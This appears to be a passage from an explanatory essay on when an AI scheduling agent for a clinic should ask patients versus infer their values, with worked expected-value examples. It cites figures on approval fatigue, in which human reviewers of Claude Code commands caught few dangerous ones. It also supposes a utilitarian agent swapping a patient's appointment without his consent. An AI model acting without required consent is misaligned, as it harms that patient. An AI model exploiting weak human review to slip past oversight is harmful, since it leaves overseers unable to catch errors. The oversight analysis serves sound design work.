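How much a delay matters depends on what happens if the user doesn't reply. If the agent can wait until a deadline and then act on its best guess, a 50% chance of a reply halves the value of a perfect answer, from 0.24 to 0.12. But if tomorrow's slot lapses without a reply, the agent gets 1.08 when Ana replies in time and 0 when she doesn't, compared with 0.84 for acting now. Asking is then better only if the chance of a timely reply is above 78%. A deadline with a sensible default is therefore nearly always better than an open-ended question.

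Higher stakes make an honest answer more valuable, while self-interest can make the answer less reliable. Multiplying every score by ten raises the value of an honest answer from 0.24 to 2.4. But if patients with severe pain always report it, and 95% of those with mild pain now claim that theirs is severe, the answer's value falls to 0.12. The clinic therefore needs a reason to expect an honest answer before it asks a high-stakes question. Ana has no reason to lie about whether two o'clock would suit her equally well, and if it would, the agent may not need Ben's slot.

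A user with a stake in the outcome also influences how the agent understands the whole case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, models' verdicts survived superficial edits but changed when the researchers altered the point of view. If the agent asks Ana five questions and Ben none, it gets more facts, but all from her side. Inference from Ana's own messages has the same weakness, so her stake in the outcome is a reason to prefer inference only if the agent has a more independent source, such as a clinician's notes.

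When people disagree about values, the agent must choose whom to ask. Ana can report her pain, but she can't settle whether urgency should come before booking order, since that choice affects every patient. The clinic manager can decide it once for all of them. The discussion is worthwhile if its burden is 5 and the resulting rule improves each of the next 500 decisions by 0.05, for a total benefit of 25. Data about past swaps can't replace the manager's decision, because past staff may have had different priorities.

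The calculation also treats a question only as a way to get information. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that Ben would agree to move. His answer would then add little information, but his actual agreement would release the clinic from its promise, which a prediction would not do. A duty-based model may therefore require the agent to ask even when it is almost certain of the answer. This makes Pochampally's distinction between permission and missing facts important. The agent would ask "Would you lose pay?" to learn a fact and "May we move you?" to get Ben's consent.

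If Ben can't be reached, the agent can estimate his loss but can't get his consent. A utilitarian agent might swap the appointments because the expected score is 0.84, despite a one-in-four chance of a net harm of 5.16. If the clinic requires consent, the agent has to leave Ben's appointment unchanged. An agent that can't get an answer can therefore rely on inference only if its moral rule permits acting on a guess.

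### Values that the agent proposes and people correct

Many designs would combine inference with asking. The agent could fill in a form with inferred values, such as "Ana's pain: severe" and "Ben's loss: 1", and let each patient correct them. Correcting a form takes less effort than filling in a blank one, and Ben might notice at once that 1 is far too low.

In *Incorporating Human Dimension in Autonomous Decision-Making on Moral and Ethical Issues*, Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka (2016) proposed a system, not yet built or tested, in which a person would enter the details of a case and separate software modules would add arguments to a shared workspace. A module with a rule such as "urgent pain comes first" would post the query "Is Ana's pain urgent?", and other modules would look for evidence on either side. The user would then see reasons for and against each option and make the decision.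 The system's advantage over a pre-filled form is that the user has to choose between options rather than approve a single answer.

Pre-filled values help only if people read them. The most relevant evidence comes from coding agents that ask for approval before they run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an approval rate of 97%, and Ji and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

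Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax's second-hand summary of Anthropic's results, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used its data to justify fewer approval prompts, so it had an interest in the result.

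These figures are only indirect evidence about wellbeing ratings. Ben knows more about his own finances than a programmer may know about an unfamiliar command, and he has a stronger reason to object. Staff who review ratings for dozens of patients are more like the programmers. If 30% of the agent's proposed ratings were wrong and staff caught errors at the rates in those tests, about 25% of the ratings would still be wrong after review early in a session, and more than 28% later on.

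People seem to examine larger proposals more carefully. According to Hyrax, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual prompts. The vendor infers that developers read plans and click through prompts by reflex, but plans may instead contain something to object to more often. Still, the clinic could reasonably show one summary of the whole swap instead of six boxes to approve, and leave out values that couldn't change the verdict.

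Users' corrections can also introduce a bias. Suppose the agent's estimates of Ana's pain are 2 points too low half the time and 2 points too high the other half, so the errors average out. Ana will probably correct the low ones and leave the high ones alone. More of the ratings are then right, but on average they are 1 point too high. Ben would also leave an overestimate of his loss in place, so letting him correct his own rating doesn't remove the bias. If both ratings are too high by the same amount, the biases may cancel out, but if Ben never opens the message, only Ana's will be inflated.

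The agent could ask Ben to enter his own ratings for the few values that decide the case before it shows him its estimates. He would then explain any large difference between his rating and the agent's. This takes him more time, but it keeps him from just accepting the agent's number. Where the clinic uses pre-filled values, it should log whether Ben confirmed each one or never opened it.

The clinic can also measure how well its staff correct the agent. It could take old cases in which the right values are known, change one value in each, and mix them into a training session. If staff catch most of the changes, their review is reliable, but if they catch only one in seven, the clinic should treat a value they approved as the agent's own estimate.
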